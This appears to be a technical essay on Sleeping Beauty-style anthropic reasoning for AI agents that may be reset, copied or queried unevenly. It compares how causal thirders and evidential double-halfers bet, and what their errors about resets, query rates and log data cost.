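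*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) divides perfect memory into three properties: the agent never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and past, present and future have a clear meaning for it. An agent that cannot tell whether it has already acted lacks the third. Schlegel and Sun study forgetting because it can be useful. For example, a seller could let a buyer inspect a secret before paying if the buyer could commit to forgetting it after declining to buy. In their model, an agent that chooses to forget still remembers making that choice, but Beauty gets no such reminder.

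An agent can be wrong about resets in either direction. Schlegel and Sun point out that a program could keep hidden copies of what it had promised to delete, unless something such as secure hardware prevents this. An agent that expects to forget may therefore keep its memories. Conversely, an operator may restore an agent from an old backup without telling it, and the agent will then mistake its second session for its first.

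### A bet when the reset is uncertain

Let r be the chance that Beauty's memory is reset after the first Tails awakening. At every awakening she can take the earlier bet, which wins x dollars if the coin landed Heads and loses 1 dollar if it landed Tails. If there is no reset, she still wakes a second time, but she remembers the first awakening and refuses the bet.

On Tails, Beauty has an average of 1 + r awakenings at which she remembers no earlier one. A causal thirder assigns credences in the proportions 1, 1 and r to the Heads awakening, the first Tails awakening and a second Tails awakening at which she doesn't remember the first, so she weighs x against 1 + r. An evidential double-halfer assigns probability (1 − r)/2 to a Tails run with one losing bet and r/2 to a Tails run with two, so she compares an expected gain of x/2 with an expected loss of (1 + r)/2. Both accept when x is greater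 than 1 + r.

If Beauty has the wrong value for r, the earlier loss formula still applies. The believed count is 1 + r using her value of r, and the true count is 1 + r using the actual value. The table shows the extreme cases for x = 1.50.

| Beauty expects on Tails | What happens on Tails | Both pairings | True value of accepting | Loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a reset | a reset | refuse | −0.25 | 0 |
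| a reset | no reset | refuse | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| no reset | a reset | accept | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| no reset | no reset | accept | 0.25 | 0 |

The two mistakes cost the same here only because 1.50 is halfway between 1 and 2. At x = 1.20, overlooking a real reset costs 40 cents per run, and expecting a reset that never happens costs 10 cents. At x = 1.80, overlooking a real reset costs 10 cents and expecting a false one costs 40 cents.

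Beauty can also discover one mistake more easily than the other. If she wrongly expects a reset, she finds out the first time the coin lands Tails, when she wakes on Tuesday and remembers Monday. If she wrongly trusts her memory, every awakening seems to be the first, so she can discover the mistake only from a record that the reset does not erase.

### Whether an awakening has already gone missing

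Beauty may also wonder whether she has already had an awakening she no longer remembers. A causal thirder assigns this a probability of r/(2 + r), or 1/3 if a reset is certain on Tails.

Double-halving assigns probabilities to whole histories. It implies that the run contains a reset with probability r/2, but it doesn't determine how likely it is that the reset has already happened. To determine that, the double-halfer needs a rule for dividing a history's probability among its awakenings. Briggs discusses an optional rule, Weak Indifference, which gives equal credence to indistinguishable positions within the same world. Under this rule, the probability that the reset has already happened is r/4, or 1/4 if a reset is certain on Tails.

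The gap widens with more awakenings. If Tails leads to ten, with a reset after each of the first nine, the thirder's credence that she has forgotten at least one is 9/11 and the double-halfer's is 9/20. As the number grows, the thirder's credence approaches 1, while the double-halfer's stays below 1/2.

Briggs also reports reasons to reject Weak Indifference. Nobody can spread credence evenly over infinitely many duplicates and keep the usual rule for adding probabilities. Someone who doesn't know where she is may have no basis for a precise credence. A double-halfer who rejects Weak Indifference has no definite answer to the question, but her choices don't depend on having one.

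The two pairings agree even on bets about whether memory was reset. Suppose a reset is certain on Tails, and each time Beauty wakes she can take a bet that wins y dollars if she has forgotten an earlier awakening and loses 1 dollar if she has not. The causal thirder compares an expected gain of y/3 with an expected loss of 2/3, so she accepts when y is greater than 2. The evidential double-halfer expects to lose 1 dollar in a Heads run and to make y − 1 dollars in a Tails run, so she also accepts when y is greater than 2. If she relied only on her credence of 1/4 that she has forgotten an awakening, she would accept only when y is greater than 3.

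This matters if another part of the system uses the agent's credence directly. Suppose a memory check costs 1 dollar and saves s dollars if the agent has forgotten an awakening. A run has 1.5 awakenings on average, and 0.5 of them follow a forgotten one, so checking every time pays when s is greater than 3. A program that checks whenever s times the agent's credence exceeds 1 dollar will have the right threshold if it uses the thirder's credence of 1/3. If it uses the double-halfer's 1/4, it won't check until s exceeds 4. With ten awakenings on Tails, the right threshold is about 1.22 dollars, but the double-halfer's credence gives about 2.22, and the missed checks can cost nearly 4.50 dollars per run.

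The two pairings can recommend different bets if Beauty knows that a reset follows Tails but treats her lack of memories as proof that today is Monday. The causal thirder then rules out Tuesday, so her credence in Heads rises to 1/2. At x = 1.50 she wrongly accepts the original bet and loses an average of 25 cents per run. An evidential double-halfer who is just as sure that it is Monday correctly refuses the bet if she realises that, after Tails, she will wake on Tuesday equally sure that it is Monday and bet the same way, because she then counts two losses on Tails. If she instead assumes that on Tuesday she will know it is not Monday, she accepts the bet, as the thirder does.

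### When acting twice does harm

So far, each repetition has added another gain or loss. Suppose instead that an agent must decide whether to place an order. One order is worth 1, but two are worth −2 in total. In half of all runs, whatever the agent decides, the system then crashes, restores the agent to its earlier state and presents the decision again. In the other half, the agent decides only once.

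Let p be the probability with which the agent orders each time. A run with one decision is worth p on average. A run with two is worth 2p(1 − p) − 2p², or 2p − 4p², because exactly one order earns 1 and two cost 2. Averaged over both kinds of run, the policy is worth

1.5p − 2p²

The best value of p is 0.375, which earns an average of 0.281 per run. An agent that ignores resets always orders and earns −0.5 on average, which is 0.781 less than the best. An agent that assumes a reset in every run orders with probability 0.25 and earns 0.25, which is 0.031 less. The first loss is 25 times the second because the loss at any p is 2(p − 0.375)² and the first agent's p is five times as far from 0.375.

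These figures hold for both pairings. Because there is only one information set here, the 2023 proof by Tewolde and colleagues implies that the evidential double-halfer accepts only the policy that is best for the run as she believes it to be. The causal thirder looks for gains from small shifts in p. As p increases, the policy's value rises to a single peak and then falls, so the causal thirder accepts only that same policy.

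The causal thirder's calculation confirms this for p = 0.375. She assigns credence 2/3 to this being her first decision, 1/8 to its being a second decision after ordering, and 5/24 to its being a second decision after not ordering. Ordering and not ordering both have an expected value of 0.25, so she has no reason to depart from the policy.

The best policy is partly random because the agent faces the same information set more than once. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) also point out that this can happen. An agent that can't randomise should never order here, since always ordering loses money.

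Missing resets can be the smaller mistake when resets are rare. Let q be the share of runs with a reset. Ordering with probability 0.25 earns 0.25 whatever q is, because it earns that much in both kinds of run. Always ordering earns 1 − 3q, which is more when q is below 1/4. If q is no more than 1/7, always ordering is the best policy, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring resets.

When memory is reset in half of all runs, even a perfect estimate of the reset rate raises the agent's earnings only to 0.281. If a record of the order survived the crash, the agent could order exactly once and earn 1 in every run.

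### What to believe after a possible loss of memory

These calculations don't settle what someone who may have lost memories should believe. The usual rule for updating starts from the agent's earlier beliefs, and a reset destroys some of them. Briggs argues that anyone who takes the threat of undetectable memory loss seriously should expect her future beliefs to depart from that rule, and that this kind of self-doubt is coherent.

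Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, traces the Sleeping Beauty dispute to a disagreement about whether rationality links beliefs across time. Schwarz thinks Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/3 if only her present evidence counts, because the set-up equally supports all four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday, and being awake rules out one of them. If her earlier beliefs also constrain her later ones, the answer is 1/2.

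In the argument for 1/2, a way of updating is better if Beauty can expect, on Sunday, that it will make her beliefs more accurate. If her memory were secure, she should wake up certain that it is Monday and with her credence in Heads unchanged. But a reset would give her the same beliefs on Tuesday. Suppose she knows the coin landed Tails. Certainty that it is Monday is perfectly accurate on Monday but badly wrong on Tuesday. Its total error over the two days is 2 by the Brier score, a standard measure that adds up squared errors. If she divides her credence equally between the days, the total is 1.

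When Beauty doesn't know how the coin landed, she must decide how to weigh the two Tails awakenings against the one Heads awakening. If she averages accuracy over the awakenings in each world, the best credences are 1/2 for the Heads awakening and 1/4 for each Tails awakening. If she adds up the accuracy instead, the best credence for each awakening is 1/3. The choice between averaging and adding is therefore very close to the original dispute, and Schwarz grants that expected accuracy alone cannot decide it.

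Schwarz defends averaging with the story of Fred, whom a machine will teleport to one moon if a coin lands Heads and to two if it lands Tails. If Fred added up instead, he would wake with credence 2/3 in Tails, just because Tails makes two of him. By similar reasoning, anyone undecided about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics would grow more confident in it without any new evidence. This may be a good reason for Fred to reject 2/3 as a belief, but it is less relevant to someone designing a causal chooser whose copies' earnings will be added up, since that agent needs the 2/3 to bet correctly.

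On Schwarz's account, the possibility of a memory reset is enough to change what Beauty should believe. If the coin lands Heads, nobody resets her memory, but she still shouldn't be certain that it is Monday, because what she should rationally believe can't depend on a coin toss she hasn't seen. The same holds if she learns about the experiment only after waking. An agent that learns late that resets are possible should therefore end up with the same beliefs as one that knew from the start.

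These beliefs differ from the double-halfer's. When Schwarz's Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in Heads rises to 2/3, as Lewis thought it should, and this exposes her to Draper and Pust's set of bets. Schwarz accepts this as a consequence of imperfect memory, but a designer has no reason to accept it when two other pairings avoid those bets.

Schwarz also constructs a sure loss for the thirder. On Sunday Beauty accepts a bet that wins 8 dollars on Heads and loses 7 on Tails. At each awakening she can say "deal", which costs her 9 dollars on Heads. On Tails it pays her 6 dollars once, provided she says it both times. A causal thirder who expects to say it at the other awakening values the deal at 1 dollar, so she accepts and loses 1 dollar overall whether the coin lands Heads or Tails. An evidential double-halfer values it at −1.50 dollars and refuses. Briggs's proof doesn't cover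 this case, because the payoff on Tails depends on what Beauty says at both awakenings together.

### Wednesday, and when the erasure happens

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran asked Schwarz how confident Beauty should be on Wednesday, when the experiment is over, that the coin landed heads. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz finds the question surprisingly hard. The intuitive answer is 1/2, but a thirder must then explain why Beauty's credence falls to 1/3 and then returns to 1/2.

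Schwarz's own approach seems at first to give Heads a probability of 2/3. It treats a possible reset as a possible split of one believer into two, a comparison that Schwarz says few others make in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*. On Tails, Monday's believer has no successor, because the reset replaces whatever she would have believed next. If her 1/4 is dropped, 1/2 remains for Heads and 1/4 for Tails. Schwarz rejects this result because Beauty can't treat still being there on Wednesday as evidence, unlike a teleported person who might have been destroyed.

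An evidential chooser can reach a credence of 1/2 directly, because she will hold whatever credence she plans for Wednesday once, and Heads and Tails are equally likely. For a causal chooser, Schwarz offers only an analogy with a bet in which the price a perfect twin pays sometimes replaces her own. The only stable price in that bet is 1/2, but Schwarz isn't sure how to apply this result to beliefs.

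The general rules for thirding and double-halving both give 1/2 on Wednesday, because Wednesday comes exactly once in every run. But they assume that Beauty's memories on Wednesday are the same after Heads as after Tails, which depends on when the researchers erase her memories. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, points out that authors describe the erasure differently. In Lewis's version, the researchers erase Monday's memories however the coin lands. In Elga's, they erase the memory of every awakening. In Schwarz's, they erase Monday's memories only after Tails.

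On Monday and Tuesday, Beauty can't tell the same awakenings apart in any of the three versions, so a mistake about which version applies loses her no money on those days with either pairing. On Wednesday, the mistake can lose her a lot. In Lewis's version, she remembers no awakening after Heads and remembers Tuesday after Tails, so she can work out how the coin landed. In Elga's version, she remembers no awakening either way. If she is in Elga's version but thinks she is in Lewis's, she becomes certain of Heads every Wednesday. She would then risk 10 dollars to win 1 on Heads, and with either pairing she would lose an average of 4.50 dollars per run.

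Ackermans also shows that Schwarz's averaging rule gives a Monday credence in Heads of 1/3 in Lewis's version, 3/7 in Elga's and 1/2 in Schwarz's own. The rule averages over every later moment at which Sunday's way of updating fixes Beauty's beliefs, and these moments can include Wednesday. With a credence of 3/7, a causal chooser accepts the original bet when x exceeds 4/3, and an evidential chooser accepts it when x exceeds 8/3. The correct threshold is 2, so neither choice rule works with this credence. Ackermans repairs the averaging rule by including only moments that Beauty cannot tell apart, which gives 1/2 in all three versions.

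### If Beauty dreams

Ackermans's main argument is against halfers who follow Lewis. Suppose that on both Monday and Tuesday, before any awakening, Beauty has a dream in which she knows she is dreaming, and that the researchers erase Monday's memories however the coin lands. In the dream she has learned nothing about the coin, so by Lewis's reasoning her credence in Heads is 1/2. But she doesn't know the day, so part of that 1/2 is her credence in Heads-and-Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule that out, and ordinary updating brings her credence in Heads below 1/2. If she considered the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, it falls to 1/3.

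A Lewisian halfer can't easily object to this update, because she updates the same way when she learns that it is Monday. But Ackermans grants that the argument fails if the researchers erase memories only after Tails, since Beauty would then remember Monday if she woke on Tuesday after Heads.

Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, presented the dreaming argument as a reason for everyone to be a thirder, but according to the 2026 paper, the argument does not refute double-halving. A double-halfer learns nothing about the coin from being awake, so she moves her credence in Heads-and-Tuesday to Heads-and-Monday. The dreams don't change how causal thirders or evidential double-halfers bet when awake.

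Ackermans still finds this way of updating counterintuitive and compares it to a case in which you don't know which day of June it is and someone tosses a coin. If it lands Heads on any day but the first, you die within five seconds. You survive, so you should be nearly sure of Tails, yet the double-halfer's rule supposedly leaves you with credence 1/2 that the coin landed Heads and it is the first of June. The general definition of double-halving avoids this result if the date of the toss counts as part of the history. There are then sixty equally likely histories, and you survive in thirty-one of them, only one of which has Heads. The double-halfer's credence in Heads is therefore 1/31, the same as the thirder's.

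## Being wrong about how often the agent is asked

So far, every instance has faced a choice and every choice has affected the payoff. But an operator might run five copies of a program and send requests to only three of them, and one of those requests might be a test whose answer nobody uses. A world can therefore contain more instances than queries (times when someone asks an instance to choose), and more queries than consequential queries (those whose answers affect the payoff).

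With separate payoffs, only the consequential queries matter to the best advance policy. An instance that nobody asks adds nothing to the total, and neither does an answer that nobody uses. Let C(Heads) and C(Tails) be the numbers of consequential queries after each result. If every query offers the usual bet, which wins x dollars on Heads and loses 1 dollar on Tails, then always accepting is worth

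[C(Heads) × x − C(Tails)] / 2

dollars per run, and the agent should accept when x is greater than C(Tails)/C(Heads).

Suppose the five copies exist only on Tails, and Heads brings one copy, which always gets a real request. The right threshold is 2, but an agent that counts instances uses 5, and one that counts queries uses 3. At an offer of 2.90, both agents refuse and forgo 45 cents per run. The result is the same for both pairings, because the argument that they make equal choices works for any count.

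A query inside a simulation can still affect the payoff. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one, which holds a smaller sum. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers an agent who may be inside the simulation that the predictor uses to decide. If she is, her choice determines whether the million is in the box, so even a causal chooser may have reason to leave the second box. An operator who didn't count simulated choices would miss the query with the most money at stake.

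### Forged money and imaginary bets

Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb invented two cases in which some queries have no consequences and the agent can't tell which. They needed a bet that is real only when it loses. In Forgery, the first case in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, someone offers you a bet on Heads whichever way a fair coin has landed. The money is real after Tails, but after Heads someone has swapped your notes and the bookmaker's for worthless forgeries that neither of you can recognise. The bet is offered either way because an offer made only after Tails would reveal how the coin landed.

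You should refuse the bet at any odds, since you can lose real money but win only forged money. Your credence in Heads should still be 1/2, because you have no reason to doubt that the coin is fair. Each run has one instance and one query, so the two pairings coincide. An agent of either kind who believes all the money is real accepts any bet at better than even odds and loses half a stake per run on average. More generous odds don't reduce the loss, because the extra winnings are forged too.

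Bets that the world will end are similar, because nobody could collect the winnings. Rees (2010), in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, reports that the bookmaker William Hill took 119 pounds in bets that the Large Hadron Collider would end the world, at odds of a million to one.

The Hallucination case has two stages. If the coin lands Tails, you get a real bet on Heads at each stage. If it lands Heads, you get one real bet and imagine the other, and you don't know which comes first. You neither win nor lose money by accepting the imaginary bet. You have the same experiences whether the coin lands Heads or Tails, so your credence in Heads should again be 1/2.

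Bradley and Leitgeb divide the possibilities into four cases, each with probability 1/4: the first and second real bets if the coin lands Tails, and the real and imaginary bets if it lands Heads. At even odds, the agent loses one stake in each Tails case, wins one stake on the real Heads bet and gets nothing from the imaginary one. The expected loss from accepting is therefore a quarter of a stake per apparent offer, or half a stake per run, since every run has two apparent offers.

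An agent who believes all the offers are real makes this mistake under either pairing. The causal thirder finds two instances in each world, so her credence is 1/2 and she considers an even bet fair. The evidential double-halfer also considers it fair, because he expects two wins on Heads and two losses on Tails. Both therefore accept at odds slightly better than even, although a Heads run contains only one real win. If they know about the hallucination, both require odds of at least 2 to 1. At odds of x to 1, the causal thirder then values accepting at (x − 2)/4 and the evidential double-halfer at (x − 2)/2.

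| Case | Apparent queries, Heads and Tails | Consequential queries, Heads and Tails | Accept when | Value per run of accepting at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | never | −0.50 |
| Hallucination | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | x is above 2 | −0.50 |
| Sleeping Beauty | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | x is above 2 | −0.50 |

A query can also lose its effect because another instance has answered first. Rees discusses a puzzle by Bovens and Rabinowicz in which three people each wear a black or a white hat, chosen independently and with equal probability. In the dark, they jointly buy a ticket for 3 pounds that pays 4 pounds if the hats are not all the same colour, which has a probability of 3/4. When the lights come on, anyone who sees two matching hats lowers her credence that the ticket will pay to 1/2 and offers to sell it for 2 pounds. At least one person always sees two matching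 hats, so the bookmaker can always buy the ticket back and make a profit of 1 pound.

The credence of 1/2 is correct. The group loses money because three people offer to sell when all the hats match but the bookmaker buys only once. If all three sales went through, 2 pounds would be a fair price. Since only one does, each person should assume a one-in-three chance that her sale goes through if the hats match, which raises the fair price to 3 pounds.

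### Whether odds reveal belief

Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that betting odds need not equal credence. In Hallucination, you avoid a sure loss only by betting as if your credence in Heads were 1/3, but this gives you no reason to believe that it is 1/3. They would therefore not let odds guide credence when the size or existence of the bet depends on what the bet is about and the agent is unaware of this. But awareness isn't quite enough. Someone who knows exactly how Hallucination works still shouldn't bet at her credence, because she can't tell which offer is real.

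For a halfer, the fair odds differ from the credence when the number of consequential queries depends on how the coin landed. Rees instead says that they differ whenever the probabilities that a run passes through each of Beauty's possible awakenings add up to more than 1, as they do in her case, where the total is 1.5. This condition is too broad, because if Beauty woke twice on Heads as well as twice on Tails, the total would be 2, but even odds would still be fair at a credence of 1/2.

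Bradley and Leitgeb turn Hallucination into Sleeping Beauty with two changes. Sleep replaces the hallucination, and amnesia keeps Beauty from noticing when a bet is her second. She is offered the Tuesday bet only if she would lose it. An even bet therefore has zero value on Monday and negative value on Tuesday. Beauty adds the two values and refuses to bet when she wakes, so she can keep her credence of 1/2 and still avoid Hitchcock's Dutch book.

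But the two cases differ for a causal chooser. In Hallucination, a single bet at even odds is bad at a credence of 1/2, because there is a 1/4 chance of a win that pays nothing. In Sleeping Beauty, a causal halfer who considers only the present bet values it at zero. She gets a negative value only if she adds Tuesday's bet to Monday's, as an evidential double-halfer does. Bradley and Leitgeb's advice to Beauty therefore depends on a choice rule that their Hallucination example doesn't need.

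The difference comes from the quarter of probability assigned to the imaginary bet. When sleep replaces the hallucination, a waking Beauty can rule that case out and must redistribute its quarter. If she divides it equally among the three remaining cases, each gets 1/3 and she is a thirder. If she gives it all to the other Heads case, she is a halfer. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano (2020) represents this choice by α, the prior probability that it is the first day if the coin landed Heads. Waking up rules out the second day after Heads, so Beauty's credence in Heads becomes α/(1 + α), which is 1/3 when α is 1/2 and 1/2 when α is 1. Milano concludes that thirders and halfers disagree about priors, as people often do, and that neither has to abandon ordinary updating.

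Draper and Pust find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock unconvincing. Conitzer reports one of their other worries about Hitchcock's argument, which is that an evidential halfer refuses the waking bets. Draper and Pust's own Dutch book, which includes a bet after Beauty learns that it is Monday, answers Bradley and Leitgeb better than a rebuttal would. Each bet is offered exactly once per run however the coin lands, so the number of bets can't make Beauty's betting odds differ from her credence. The Dutch book works against Lewis's halfer under either choice rule, but not against the two sound pairings, the causal thirder and the evidential double-halfer, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them to the other.

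Another reply is that the causal halfer loses money but is not irrational. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares her to someone playing a game with a clone. Each player has a box, and a fair coin determines whether both boxes hold 60 dollars or both are empty. You keep what is in your own box if you open it, but you pay 40 dollars for each empty box that either of you opens. Whatever your clone does, opening your box raises your expected payoff by 10 dollars. But if you both open your boxes, you each expect to lose 10 dollars. Beauty's waking bets can have the same payoffs, with her other awakening as the clone. This may clear the causal halfer of irrationality, but a designer decides what both players are like, and has no reason to build a pair that each lose an average of 10 dollars per run.

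### What the bookmaker knows

*Beauty and the Bets* (Hitchcock 2004) shows why the bookmaker must not know more than Beauty. It describes a second set of bets, aimed at the thirder, that breaks this condition. In Conitzer's presentation, Beauty pays 15 dollars on Sunday for a ticket that pays 30 on Heads. On Monday only, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 20 dollars that pays 30 on Tails, a fair price for someone whose credence in Tails is 2/3. She loses 5 dollars either way, because she gains 15 and loses 20 if the coin lands Heads, and loses 15 and gains 10 if it lands Tails.

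The bookmaker has to know that it is Monday. If he offered the Tails ticket at every awakening, Beauty would buy it twice on Tails and finish 5 dollars ahead. So the thirder loses because she assumes two consequential queries on Tails when there is only one. An evidential double-halfer who assumes the same also finds the ticket fair, since she weighs a half chance of losing 20 dollars against a half chance of gaining 10 dollars twice.

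If Beauty knows the bookmaker's plan, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Under either pairing, she then has a credence of 1/2 and expects to buy only once, so she refuses.

An ignorant bookmaker isn't enough to satisfy Hitchcock's condition, because someone else might stop him from making the offer on Tuesday, with the same effect. Conitzer therefore applies the condition to the whole process that brings the bets to Beauty, and no part of it may use information that she lacks. Forgery and Hallucination seem to fail this test, because the swapped notes and the imaginary bet both depend on how the coin landed. In Hitchcock's main Dutch book, the bookmaker offers the same real bet whenever he and Beauty are awake. This difference seems a good reason to resist the comparison with Beauty, although Bradley and Leitgeb could reply that the researchers also use the coin to decide whether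 to wake her on Tuesday.

The condition keeps the philosophical argument fair, but people dealing with an agent in use don't have to follow it. A customer who knows more than the agent may ask only when the answer will favour the customer. Rees describes an everyday version, taken from Eriksson and Rabinowicz. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in a claim can reasonably refuse a bet on it at 4 to 1, because a bookmaker who wants to make money probably has grounds for thinking the claim less likely than that. The agent needs to know how often it receives offers after each result, which depends on how the people making the offers decide when to ask.

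### When nobody asks most instances

Suppose a system asks each instance with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and there is one instance on Heads and two on Tails. A run then averages 0.1 queries on Heads and 0.2 on Tails, so the right threshold for x is still 2.

Being asked raises the double-halfer's credence in Tails, because a run with more instances is more likely to contain a query. The chance of at least one query is 0.1 on Heads and 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, on Tails. By the general rule for double-halving, her credence in Tails when someone asks her is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.1), or about 0.655, which is almost the thirder's 2/3. The thirder's credence stays at the 2/3 she had on waking, because every instance is equally likely to get a query.

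The double-halfer's new credence gives Tails odds of 1.9 to 1. To reach the correct 2 to 1, she must multiply by the average number of queries in Tails runs that have at least one, which is 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. If she still multiplies by 2 because two instances exist, she demands 3.8 to 1. At an offer just below 3.8, she refuses a bet worth almost 9 cents per run, or 60 cents per query. The error comes from the shortcut of multiplying her credence in Tails by the number of instances. The full definition of her pairing prevents it by giving separate probabilities to Tails runs with one query and with two.

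| Chance that an instance gets a query | Double-halfer's credence in Tails when asked | Right multiplier | x she demands if she still multiplies by 2 | Largest loss per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.655 | 1.05 | 3.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.666 | 1.01 | 3.98 | 0.66 |

The error grows with the number of instances. With ten instances on Tails and a query rate of 0.1, the right odds are 10 to 1. The double-halfer's credence in Tails already corresponds to odds of about 6.5 to 1, so if she multiplies by ten, she demands about 65 to 1.

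The agent would have been safer ignoring the query rate. If there are two instances on Tails and she keeps her credence at 1/2 and her multiplier at 2, she gets the right answer. She goes wrong when she updates her credence on the fact that she is being asked but leaves the multiplier unchanged.

A causal thirder needs only the ratio of expected queries on Tails to expected queries on Heads. If she believes the query rate is 0.3 when it is 0.1, she compares 0.6 with 0.3 instead of 0.2 with 0.1, and her threshold is still 2. The error also cancels for the double-halfer if she uses the same wrong rate throughout. At 0.3, her credence gives odds of 1.7 to 1 and her multiplier is about 1.18, so her threshold is also 2. But if she takes her credence from records of real runs and calculates the multiplier from the wrong rate, her threshold becomes 1.9 × 1.18, or about 2.24.

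Errors about the query rate cancel only when the rate is the same after Heads and after Tails. Suppose the system is busier after Tails and queries each instance with probability only 0.05. Heads and Tails then each produce 0.1 queries on average, and the right threshold is 1. An agent of either kind that assumes equal rates refuses good offers between 1 and 2 and forgoes up to 5 cents per run, or 50 cents per query.

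### Probabilities taken from a log

A designer can avoid estimating these rates by letting the agent learn from a log of past queries. If the log has one line per consequential query, two thirds of the lines follow Tails, whether the system queries every instance or one in ten.

A causal agent that uses this share as its credence compares x/3 with 2/3 and accepts when x is above 2. It doesn't need an explicit count, because the number of lines in the log already depends on the number of instances, the resets and the query rate.

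An evidential agent that multiplies the same share by 2 counts the queries twice, as the evidential thirder does, and demands 4 to 1. To use the log correctly, it needs to know which lines belong to the same run. It can then look at the runs with at least one query and use the share that were Tails runs as its credence. Its multiplier is the average number of queries in those Tails runs. If the log doesn't identify runs, the agent should use the original share and multiply by 1. With separate payoffs, it then chooses exactly as the causal thirder does.

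A causal agent that learns this way needs a log with the right lines. In Hallucination, a log of apparent offers has two lines for each result, so Tails appears half the time, and a causal agent that relies on the log accepts losing bets. Removing duplicates can cause similar losses. If the system asks every instance but the log keeps only the first query in each run, the share of Tails falls to 1/2, and the causal agent accepts offers between 1 and 2, losing up to 50 cents per run. The evidential agent that multiplies by 2 is then right. If queries are rare, removing duplicates hardly affects the causal agent. At a rate of 0.1, its threshold falls only from 2 to 1.9, which costs at most half a cent per run, while the evidential agent demands 3.8.

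A log can also be out of date. If an operator raises the number of instances on Tails from two to four, two thirds of the old lines still show Tails. Until enough new lines arrive, a causal agent will accept some losing offers between 2 and 4.

### Finding the error

A tester can find the error by comparing the number of queries per run that the agent's calculation assumes with the number in the records, separately for Heads and Tails. For an evidential double-halfer who updates her credence on being asked, the relevant runs are those with at least one query. At a query rate of 0.1, about 95 per cent of such Tails runs contain only one. If she multiplies by 2 because she expects two queries every time, the tester will probably find the mistake in the first such Tails run in the log.

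If she has kept her credence at 1/2, the tester must include the runs in which nobody asked her anything. The averages are then 0.2 queries on Tails and 0.1 on Heads, a ratio of 2, which is the multiplier she needs. If the tester leaves out those runs, the ratio falls to 1.05. She would then accept almost any offer above even odds and lose up to nearly 5 cents per run.

For a causal thirder, the tester should compare her odds on Tails with the ratio of total queries on Tails to total queries on Heads. This test takes longer. If her credence in Tails is 1/2 and the true share of queries on Tails is 2/3, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 28 runs when the system asks every instance, and after about 220 runs at a query rate of 0.1.

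A tester who counts only queries won't find the error in Forgery or Hallucination, because the agent is right about how many offers it seems to get. The tester has to compare the bets the agent accepted with the payments in its account. In Hallucination, an agent that accepts everything will record four bets over one Heads run and one Tails run, but the account will show only three payments, and the missing one is always a win.

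## Mistaking which instances are alike

An agent may know how many instances exist and how often each has to choose, and still be wrong about which of them are like itself. Two instances can be alike in that they see the same things, so that neither can tell which one it is, or in that they make the same choice. Usually both are true, but two copies of a program can see different request numbers and still make the same choice, because the number doesn't affect it.

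A causal thirder only needs to know how many instances see what she sees, since that settles her credence. An evidential double-halfer also needs to know how many choose as she does. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) points out that the double-halfer is guaranteed to accept the best advance policy only if every instance in her exact situation acts as she does and nobody else does. The guarantee also requires her to care about the other instances' payoffs as much as her own.

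### A detail that has nothing to do with the coin

Suppose Beauty sees a coloured label each time she wakes. For each awakening, the researchers pick the colour independently at random from K equally likely ones, so she learns nothing from the label about the coin or the day. The labels don't affect the payoffs, so she should still accept the usual bet, which wins x dollars on Heads and loses 1 dollar on Tails, when x is above 2.

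Each colour now has its own information set. A Heads run contains a red label with probability 1/K. A Tails run has two chances of one, so the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/K)². By the general rule for double-halving, Beauty's credence in Heads when she sees red, or any other colour, is

K/(3K − 1)

After a red awakening, an evidential double-halfer's credence in Heads is 1/2 with one colour and 0.4 with two, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of colours, K, grows. A causal thirder compares the expected numbers of red awakenings, which are 1/K on Heads and 2/K on Tails. Her credence in Heads is therefore 1/3 for every K, so she always bets at 2 to 1.

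A strict double-halfer, who links her choice only to instances with the same label, also bets at 2 to 1. With two colours, she considers Tails 1.5 times as likely as Heads. Tails runs with at least one red label have 4/3 red labels on average, and 1.5 × 4/3 = 2. When there are so many colours that labels almost never repeat, she has almost no other instances to link her choice to and reasons as the causal thirder does.

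But Beauty may well think she would choose the same whatever the colour. If she therefore links her choice to every instance, she multiplies by 2 instead of 4/3 and demands 3 to 1. In general, she demands 4 − 2/K.

| Number of colours | Double-halfer's credence in Heads | x demanded by causal thirder and strict double-halfer | x demanded if she links all instances | Largest loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
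| 1 | 0.500 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 2 | 3.80 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.333 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

With ten instances on Tails and labels that never repeat, the evidential double-halfer demands odds of 100 to 1 when 10 to 1 would be enough, and she can forgo nearly 45 dollars per run. She now bets as the evidential thirder does, although she still follows the halfer's rule for belief.

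As with the query rate, she would be safe if she ignored the labels altogether. She goes wrong because they affect her credence but not her links. She also goes wrong if labels never repeat and she keeps her credence at 1/2 but links only to instances with her own label. She then counts only one loss on Tails, so she accepts any bet at better than even odds, as the causal halfer does, and can lose up to 50 cents per run.

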